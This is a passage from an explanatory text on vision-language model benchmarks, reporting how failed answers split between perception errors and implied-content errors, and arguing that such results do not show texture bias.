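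*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed answers from 24 models by cause. It found that 53% were errors of perception, such as misjudging size, geometry or the direction something faces, and 41% were errors about things the picture only implies. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason, much as the classifiers of 2021 shared their errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on tasks such as reading text and following objects, also found consistent weaknesses on things people see easily.

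None of these results is evidence of texture bias. Counting mugs and judging which way something faces require a model to find objects and relate their positions, and it could fail at these tasks whatever cue it uses to recognise a mug. The percentages also depend on which questions the researchers chose, and the First Exam favours questions on which a failure would be surprising. To find out whether texture plays a part, researchers would have to change only the surfaces in such pictures and see whether the answers change.
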